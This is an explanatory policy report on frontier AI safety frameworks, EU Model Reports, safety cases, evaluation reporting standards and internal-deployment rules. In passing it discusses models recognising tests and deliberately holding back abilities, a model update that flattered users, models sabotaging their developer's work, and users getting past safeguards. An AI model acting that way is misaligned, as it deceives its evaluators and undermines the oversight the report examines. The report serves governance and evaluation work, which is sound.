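According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act required a "safety and security protocol" that detailed testing procedures and designated senior compliance staff. The amended act instead lists California's ten matters, with one difference in the sentence that introduces them. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" the matters, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

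Nobody can yet know how much this will matter, since New York's duty begins in January 2027. If a framework's entire treatment of item 5 is "we engage third parties where appropriate", it describes an approach, but it is hard to call that a detailed description of how the company handles outside assessment, and New York penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document. "Handles" also suggests present practice more than intention, although a court might well treat the verbs as synonyms. A company covered by all three laws will presumably write one framework to the strictest wording, so New York's wording could raise the standard in the other states too.

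The EU Code, whose requirements the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is in substance the most demanding of the four because it specifies part of what the framework must contain. Its wording looks milder because Measure 1.1 asks for a "high-level description" of the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk.

| | California and Illinois | New York | EU Code |
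|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | High-level account of processes, with specific contents |
| Thresholds | Developer's own; tiers optional | Same | Measurable tiers for the four main risks, at least one not yet reached |
| Forecast of higher tiers | None | None | Required, with reasons |
| Limit on going ahead | Only what the framework promises | Same | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
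| Quality standard | None | None | At least state of the art |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Changes | Published with a justification within 30 days | Same | Changelog, version number and date; AI Office gets access within five business days |
| Public version | Full text, with redactions | Same | Summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

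A tier in the Code is a level of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The framework must explain how the company uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it would need at each tier. The framework must also set trigger points for lighter tests during development. METR's template suggests running these tests at every doubling of effective computing power and before giving a model new tools, among other points.

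The company's yearly review covers whether it followed its framework as well as whether the framework is adequate. The company has to identify and explain any departures from the framework, and plan remedies for any that might happen again. In Illinois, outside auditors will do a similar check from 2028.

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires the company to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a company put the 10th percentile for its next cyber tier at three months away, it would be estimating a one-in-ten chance of reaching that tier within three months.

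These forecasts are useful mainly because safeguards take time to build. If the security required at the next tier takes nine months to install, a 10% chance of needing it in three months is a strong reason to have started already. Officials can also compare old forecasts with later models and see which companies are repeatedly surprised. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so an incorrect forecast is not in itself a broken promise. No state law requires anything similar.

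### One framework for several laws

METR's template is an attempt to meet the Code and SB 53 with one document, though it draws mainly on the Code. The November 2025 version marks whether each clause comes from the specific items in Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, the general call for a high-level description, SB 53, or none of these. The passages that METR traces to SB 53 include the commitment to incorporate outside standards and a check for conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

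The markings also show where METR had to interpret the law. METR reads the "high-level description" as covering five of the Code's ten commitments, from identifying risks to securing the model. A company with a narrower reading could write a much shorter framework. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with either law, and does not consider it state of the art, which the Code requires, so a company that only filled in the blanks would risk falling short.

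The Code requires a measurable tier for harmful manipulation. METR offers detailed tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but leaves the manipulation tier blank for the company to define. The reason may be that a company can hardly define a measurable tier without a test it trusts, and Anthropic's manipulation test on Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

The template also shows how thresholds can change. The August 2025 version had a tier for models that could succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. In November METR raised this threshold to 40 hours and called for stronger security at the new level. For cyberattacks, it kept the eight-hour tier and added another at 40 hours. Replacing a tier, unlike adding one, removes the old commitment. This hardly matters in a template, but if a company replaced a tier just as its models approached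 it, a regulator would want to know why. The Code's changelog and the justifications published under the state laws should make such changes much easier to spot.

### How researchers score frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so that readers could check their judgements.

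The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Subject | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
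| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is probably the most useful to a regulator, because a company can't easily argue that a commitment is impossible when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest for governance, even though companies can copy governance arrangements from other industries. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

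No company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A proper tolerance states a probability and a severity. METR's template cites an example from earlier research, which is no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is debatable but specific, whereas the frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks.

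The wording was often too loose to enforce. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in passages on important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry because each company can point to a competitor's release to defend its own. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear justification.

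These scores should be read with caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they assessed the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that companies may not do what they write. A company could also do more than it writes, since state penalties for broken commitments now give it a reason to promise less. The benchmark comes from mature industries and does not test compliance with SB 53 or the Code, so 18% does not mean that a typical framework falls 82% short of the law's requirements. The scores also predate California's duties, which began in January 2026. They are best used as a baseline for checking whether legal force has made the commitments firmer or vaguer.

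### The EU Model Report

The EU's version of a risk report is the Safety and Security Model Report. A signatory to the Code must write one before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The signatory may cover several models in one report if it can't explain its handling of one without referring to the others, and smaller companies may give less detail. Commitment 7 of the Code sets out the report's contents in seven measures.

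Under Measure 7.1, a company must describe the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. The description must cover each version that the company sells or uses, including differences in safeguards, so a report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have to explain what Mythos users can do that Fable users can't. The company must also provide the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) and specify the principles the model should follow and the subjects it should refuse to help with.

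The most important part of the report is the company's reasons for proceeding, required by Measure 7.2. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margin. This margin must account for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understate its abilities, and users who get around the safeguards. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which makes those conditions much harder to explain away if they occur. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

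Measure 7.3 requires the supporting evidence. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full ability. It must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain its methods. It must also describe every safety measure and its limitations, how the company protects the model against theft, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

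This measure requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which may turn out to be one of the most valuable requirements. A low score on a weapons test could mean that the model lacked the knowledge, that it refused to answer or that the test software broke, and a few transcripts can often show which. Random selection stops the company from picking flattering ones. However, if something went wrong in 10% of a test's runs, five random samples would miss it about 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, and it probably should for the tests on which a release depends.

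Under Measure 7.4, signatories must normally use qualified evaluators who are financially and otherwise independent of them. They must include any available reports from those evaluators and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain their choice of evaluators. A signatory that used no independent evaluators must show either that it searched early and found nobody qualified, or that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one.

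Under Measure 7.5, a company tells the AI Office if it has found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, or if its model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The AI Office needs this information because other developers' models may soon raise the same problems. The state laws have no equivalent requirement.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A serious incident, a near miss, new tools for the model or a better testing method might do so. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before the change reaches the market. By contrast, no state law requires the company to revise its transparency report if users find a reliable way round the safeguards a month after release, although repeating its old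 claims could then be a misleading statement.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. This deadline may seldom matter. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and a company releasing models at that pace will usually be writing a new report before the old one is six months old.

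Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The Office may therefore see the company's reasons up to three weeks before it sees most of the evidence. The Code leaves the release decision to the company and does not require the AI Office to approve the report first.

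Even a complete report does not settle whether a developer complies with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

Full assessments of every minor model would waste a great deal of work. The Code therefore allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must decide this separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

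- the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly update is not required either. The company must still write a Model Report that justifies the comparison. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model is the obvious candidate, but a new flagship will usually fail the second condition.

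The reference model must either have gone through the full process, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, the company must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception for older models is convenient but weak, because it lets a company compare a new model with one that never had a full assessment under the Code. If a reference model stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and during that time it could keep selling the new model based on a comparison that no longer holds.

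### Safety cases

Measure 7.2 calls for a justification but doesn't specify its form. A safety case is the natural choice. It breaks a claim into steps, gives evidence for each step and addresses the reasons a step might fail. The invented example below uses METR's 40-hour cyber tier.

| Part | Example | Place in the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk of large-scale cyberattacks. | Measure 7.2 |
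| Argument | Our framework accepts this risk if a model cannot run multi-day attacks by itself and we check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. Both conditions hold. | Measure 7.2 |
| Evidence | The model solved half of the challenges that take an expert 12 hours, well below our limit of 40. Outside testers found the same. The identity checks stopped every test customer with false papers. | Measures 7.3 and 7.4 |
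| Rebuttal | The model may have recognised the test and held back. Customers may also build better tools for it than our testers did. | Measures 7.2 and 7.3 |
| Reply | A version that we trained to try its hardest reached 15 hours, which leaves a wide margin for better tools. We will reassess if any later test exceeds 25 hours. | Measure 7.2 |

Setting out the argument like this shows critics which parts to question. They might ask how many false customers the company tried, or whether training the model to try its hardest worked. The most important question is why the limit is 40 hours, a number the risk report takes directly from the framework. If a 20-hour attack could shut down a hospital network, the claim could be false even if all the evidence in the table were true.

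Safety cases for frontier models typically rest on one or more of three kinds of argument listed by Stelling and colleagues. An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The example combines inability and control arguments. As models improve, inability arguments fail one after another, and companies have to rely more on the other two, which are harder to support because the evidence must cover determined attackers or the model's behaviour when nobody is testing it.

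METR's template requires a safety case before a company internally uses a model that can complete those 40-hour machine-learning projects. The case must show that the model will not sabotage the company or cause AI development to accelerate unsafely, and both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve it. The state laws do not require a safety case for any model.

### Where company documents fit

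Anthropic was writing risk reports before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules. METR's template cites Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report as a source of safeguards against models that undermine their developer's work. It also cites Anthropic's use of an independent review as an example of outside assurance, though METR did the review.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is the same type of document, since it argues for a conclusion about the risk from actual models. The system card for Fable 5.1 later raised the risk estimate after incidents in tests. It served as an update under Measure 7.6, since the Code lists incidents among the grounds for one. The argument can be split between two documents because a Model Report may refer to reports that the AI Office already has.

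The new estimate of "low" is harder to use because readers can judge whether it is acceptable only by comparing it with a limit, which the framework should set. Unless the framework specifies the level of risk at which Anthropic would stop, readers can see that the risk rose but not how close it came to that level.

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its practices under the EU Code belongs with safety frameworks because it describes general practice. It can help officials understand how the company reaches its decisions, but it can't replace a justification for releasing a particular model. OpenAI's system cards contain public evidence for such a justification, and the full argument for each model belongs in the Model Report that the AI Office receives.

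## Evaluation and validation reports

Model cards and risk reports take most of their evidence from tests. Evaluation reports describe those tests, and validation reports give an independent judgement of whether a model or a test is fit for its purpose.

Evaluating a model means measuring what it does under particular conditions. Verifying a test means checking that the testers ran it as they specified, for instance that they used the right model and added up the marks correctly. Validating a test means checking that it serves its purpose, usually to support a claim such as "this model cannot help a beginner grow a dangerous virus". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these activities TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In August 2026 it released a draft method for designing assessments around them (American National Standards Institute,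 *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

A correctly run test can still fail to support the claim based on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. This was the same score as its older model o1. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which a model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

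OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But o3 was probably better than o1 at virology despite their equal scores. The easier version may have stopped separating strong models from weaker ones. (The question sets also differed slightly, so the two pairs of scores are not perfectly comparable.) Verification would not have caught this problem, because correctly calculated scores can still lead to a mistaken conclusion.

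### Model validation in banking

The validation report comes from banking. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their possible losses, and a bad model can lead to bad decisions across a whole portfolio. In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on this risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

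On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* from the consultancy Management Solutions finds that the new text keeps the core of the 2011 framework but is less prescriptive and ties the amount of work more closely to the risk.

SR 26-2 covers the development and use of models, their validation and monitoring, governance, and models that banks buy from other companies. Its account of validation has three components. Take a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay:

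- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They might ask whether a model built on data from years of low interest rates can cope with high ones.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, something is wrong.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking whether changes in its customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable.

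Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use until validation is complete.

The guidance calls for independence as part of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to make others act on their findings. It also warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. But it doesn't require a separate validation department, and it states that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the organisation is structured. Internal auditors check whether the bank's validation practices work rather than repeating the validation.

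This guidance is a limited precedent for AI law. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. It also expressly excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

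### What carries over to frontier models

The first difficulty is that a frontier model has many purposes, while a credit model has one. It makes little sense to ask whether Claude or GPT "works", so validators need to assess a specific claim instead of the whole model. For example, they can ask whether a set of tests supports a company's claim that a release won't help beginners make biological weapons.

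The banking practice of reviewing a model's conceptual soundness partly applies to frontier models. Nobody has a theory of large language models that would let a reviewer check a model's design the way a statistician checks a regression. The banking guidance allows for models whose theory is hard to examine, and suggests using measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models instead. For frontier models, reviewers will usually learn more by examining the design of the tests, including whether the questions resemble the steps a real attacker would find hard and whether a low score would rule out the ability being tested.

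Outcomes analysis fits AI developers least well. A bank with 10,000 loans can compare its predictions with 10,000 outcomes, but a developer that estimates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe gets only one outcome a year. A year without one provides almost no evidence about whether the estimate is right, because it has a 99% probability if the estimate is correct and a 95% probability if the true risk is five times higher. Developers can still check smaller predictions, such as how often users will get past a safeguard or when the next model will reach a capability tier. A good record on these would make the larger estimates somewhat more believable but would not confirm them.

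Banks' practices of monitoring and effective challenge also suit AI developers. Monitoring is needed because developers often change their models and safeguards, which can quickly make a validation out of date. For effective challenge, a developer can appoint expert reviewers from outside the team that built the model. Giving those reviewers enough authority is harder, since a reviewer who can't delay a launch may have little influence once the company has scheduled it. For urgent releases, a developer could adapt the banks' approach to urgent needs by limiting a new model to a few customers until the reviewers finish.

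In their guidance, the agencies also describe validating a vendor's model as an important part of managing the risk, even though a bank may never see the model's code or data. Similarly, a hospital or bank that builds a product on a frontier model can test whether the model suits its own use even if it can't examine how the developer made it.

None of the four laws requires a document called a validation report. The EU Code's requirement for independent evaluators comes closest, but an outside tester who runs another test produces another evaluation report. Validation also requires someone independent to assess whether the tests together support the decision to release the model.

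### What a test report must state

A validator can do little with a score alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of what else to report. It sets a reporting standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method) that test chemical and biological abilities. Most of its requirements make sense for other subjects too.

**Model version.** A company can change a model's weights, instructions, filters or software without changing its product name, so the name alone does not identify what was tested. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and the model kept the same name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examined the "fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system that produced them. In 69,600 observations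 of six model names over two months, no name had a fingerprint stable enough to identify one fixed system, even when the name included a date. A changed fingerprint may reflect only new hardware or software, so this doesn't prove that the models behaved differently. Still, a report should give the exact version and the dates of testing, and state whether the company released that version.

**Safeguards.** Because refusals can lower a score, the report should state which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to get past them. Ideally the company tests the model both with and without safeguards.

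Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers can write better prompts, let the model think for longer, train it on similar tasks, or give it tools such as web search and software that helps it work through many steps. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which single techniques of this kind raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A low score with little elicitation is therefore weak evidence of safety. A useful report lists the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts, and says roughly how many hours the testers spent.

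**Scoring.** Readers need to know the number of questions, the form of the answers, who wrote the answer key and, for open-ended answers, who or what graded them. AI graders are cheap, but they may give higher scores to answers from models in their own family, so testers should compare a sample of the AI grades with grades from human experts.

A score is easier to interpret beside a baseline, such as the score of a person or another model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They disclose that this comparison is also flawed, because the humans had taken the harder version of the virology test. Humans and models should take the same test under conditions as similar as possible,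 and the report should describe any differences.

**Uncertainty.** Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that answered 20 of 33 such questions correctly would score 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 77%. Running the same questions many times would show how much the model's answers vary, but not how it would do on other questions of the same kind, which is what a regulator usually wants to know. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, uses a statistical model to estimate that broader accuracy and to separate the sources of variation. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks.

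**Contamination.** A model's training data may have included the test questions, or discussions of them, so a high score could reflect memory rather than ability. The report should state whether the questions were public, when the testers wrote them and how the company searched its training data for them. NIST has started a testing programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. The programme will begin with models that process images as well as text.

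**Test awareness.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hold back an ability. Testers can look for comments about being tested in the model's written reasoning and compare its behaviour in more and less realistic tests. They should report how they looked for signs of test awareness, how often they found them, and whether the results differed in those cases. Finding no signs is only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

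Before the test, the company should write down which scores would change its decision. Otherwise, it can fit the threshold to the result. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI systems in high-stakes work, describes a system with an average score of 0.92. It would have failed two parts of the test, including how well it described limitations, if its developers had required at least 0.80 on every part. They had set no such minimum beforehand, and the system's card records this omission as a finding.

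### The reporting standards compared

STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to particular kinds of test. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. Everything must appear in one document, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline reported only in the benchmark's original paper. A company may leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

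EvalCards and Evaluation Cards have confusingly similar names but are separate proposals. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary of all the tests of one model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built an online system that gathers published results from many sources and flags missing information. Their broader framework also covers matters that their system does not yet record. (Audit Cards, another proposal, describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' access and resources.)

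| Item | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and its relation to the released one | Model name | Standardised name that links variants |
| Purpose of the test | Specific threat and ability | Ability or safety feature | Goals and context |
| Scores that would change the conclusion | Yes | No field | Advance commitments, recorded elsewhere |
| Safeguards during the test | Yes, with attempts to get past them | No field | In the framework |
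| Elicitation and tools | Prompts, attempts, tools and limits | Prompting method | Prompt and generation settings |
| Scoring | Questions, answer key, graders and their agreement | Metric | Metric, traced to the exact part of the benchmark |
| Baselines | Human score, or a reason for using another | No field | In the framework |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | No field | Differences between runs and sources |
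| Contamination | Not in the checklist | No field | In the framework |
| Test awareness | Not in the checklist | No field | In the framework |
| Outside testers | Developer's part in any joint test design | Name, risk, result and link | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result |

STREAM is the best of these for a regulator who must judge one important test, but it needs extra lines for contamination and test awareness. It also measures only how fully a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks for describing a very poor test in detail. EvalCards works better as a cover sheet because its layout makes gaps obvious. One of its sample cards, for the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, has no metric for six of its 11 capability tests and no safety results. Evaluation Cards is most useful for comparing many models, because computers can read its records.

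NIST AI 800-2 gives advice for each stage of a benchmark test instead of a form to fill in. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the stages as setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft concentrates on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on the draft, asked NIST to give equal attention to reliability, since a model can be accurate on average and still fail unpredictably.

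NIST published AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but has not issued a final version. It has since released other drafts, most recently *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, which is open for comment until 22 February. (Uplift studies measure how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task.) A developer could still cite AI 800-2 in the part of its safety framework that covers outside standards, but it should name the draft and its date. Following this voluntary guidance would not prove that a test was sound.

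NAAIMES (2026), an international guide completed in July 2026, has a similar limit because it covers automated tests but not the interpretation of results, which is where the error in the o3 example occurred. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents. The guide comes from a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

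### How well developers report their tests

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They examined every chemical and biological benchmark in each report. Usually two reviewers scored a test separately, then all three reviewers settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object. The table lists some of the tests and how many of the applicable criteria each one met at least partly.

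| Model | Test | Criteria satisfied at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Companies could improve their reports considerably by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly. No report gave a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Security and commercial secrecy may explain some of these gaps, but a company can redact the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show readers how hard it is.

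This is a small and rather old sample. The reports predate STREAM and the reporting duties in all four laws, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already relatively open. They also helped write STREAM, so they were scoring the reports against their own standard. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The scores are a fair starting point for measuring progress but aren't a reliable guide to the current state of the industry.

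Evidence from a much larger collection supports the same conclusion. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing details may be in documents the system did not collect. The disagreements are harder to dismiss and are a good reason not to treat a single reported score as settled.

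### From a score to an evidence entry

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with an invented model, Apex 2.7. Its model card might contain only this sentence: "Apex 2.7 scored 47.3% on a test of laboratory protocols, well below human experts." The fuller entry below combines figures from several of their samples, slightly adapted, and adds invented lines on contamination and test awareness.

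| Item | Evidence entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot give beginners expert-level help with laboratory work. |
| Model version | Apex 2.7-post, identical to the public release |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, a content filter and removal of dangerous knowledge, all active; testers tried 47 ways of getting past the refusals |
| Test | 48 open-ended questions with about six steps each |
| Scoring | One point per correct step; three experts graded each answer without knowing whether a human or a model wrote it |
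| Standard result | 47.3% (95% interval 42.1–52.5%) |
| With better supporting software | 52.6% (47.9–57.3%) |
| With that software, longer limits and the best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9–68.5%) |
| Human baseline | 15 experts averaged 62% (51.7–72.3%) |
| Pass mark, set in advance | Below 60% counts strongly against the ability; 60% or more calls for further tests |
| Contamination | Testers wrote the questions privately; a search of the training data found no copies |
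| Test awareness | The model mentioned a test in 6% of its answers; those answers scored no lower |
| Known limits | No questions about pathogens that people have used as weapons |

The original sentence was accurate, but the fuller entry makes its claim much less secure. With the strongest elicitation, the model scored above the pass mark and about as well as the experts. The company might fairly object that its testers used the graders' marks to choose the best of five answers, which a beginner could not do. The 52.6% result did not use the graders' marks this way, but the model had less time for each answer. Nobody tested the model with the longer limits and without using the graders' marks.

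The results support only the claim that the released model, with standard prompting, scores below the experts' average. Before accepting the broader claim that the test rules the ability out, a validator should ask for the missing run and for another on a version of the model without safeguards.

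## Reports on models used inside the company

Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). No state law required a transparency report on the model during those six weeks, because the laws define deployment as supplying a model to a third party. In April, Anthropic released the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and the company feared that a general release would speed up attacks. If Anthropic had not released the model to those partners either, the laws would still not have required a transparency report.

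Companies use models internally for varying lengths of time before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; revised May 2026), a legal commentary, cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

A model can also be riskier inside a company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. If it helps to build the next model, it could also pass on errors or sabotage to that model. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem, because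 an internal model doesn't get the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a released model soon attracts.

### What the three states require

All three states require a large frontier developer to send the authorities a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but the states have different rules for changing that schedule.

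Under the California Legislature's text, a developer may choose any other reasonable schedule if it specifies the schedule in writing to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the New York State Legislature's amending bill, a developer may use a different schedule only if it requests one and the new office agrees.

Illinois's rule is less clear. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's wording, under which the developer "specified" the schedule, but added "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which is close to New York's wording. The Agency's agreement could apply to the schedule or only to the updates. It more likely applies to the schedule, since a company hardly needs an agency's agreement to send it updates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also reads the law this way. A developer could reply that lawmakers who wanted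 New York's rule would also have copied the word "requested". The safe course is to file every three months unless the Agency has agreed to another schedule.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default schedule | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Another schedule | Developer decides, if reasonable | Office must agree | Agency must probably agree |
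| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Power to pass summaries to other government bodies | None stated | Yes | None stated |

Read literally, the words "any assessment" require no summary from a company that has assessed nothing. The duty to assess comes from what the company commits to in its own safety framework about internal use. In Illinois, the framework duty starts a year after the reporting duty, so until then the duty to assess will have to come from the frameworks that companies publish for California and New York.

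The framework must also cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper criticise the laws for leaving this word undefined. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. Staff may also begin with a few experiments and gradually come to depend on a model without anyone making a decision that would prompt the review.

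Kwon and Casper also doubt that quarterly summaries can keep up. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company may have classed each change as too small to report. The next summary contains the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, and neither California nor New York gives officials a way to verify it. Employees may be the best remaining source of information. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report serious dangers, but Kwon and Casper find no such protection in New York's act.

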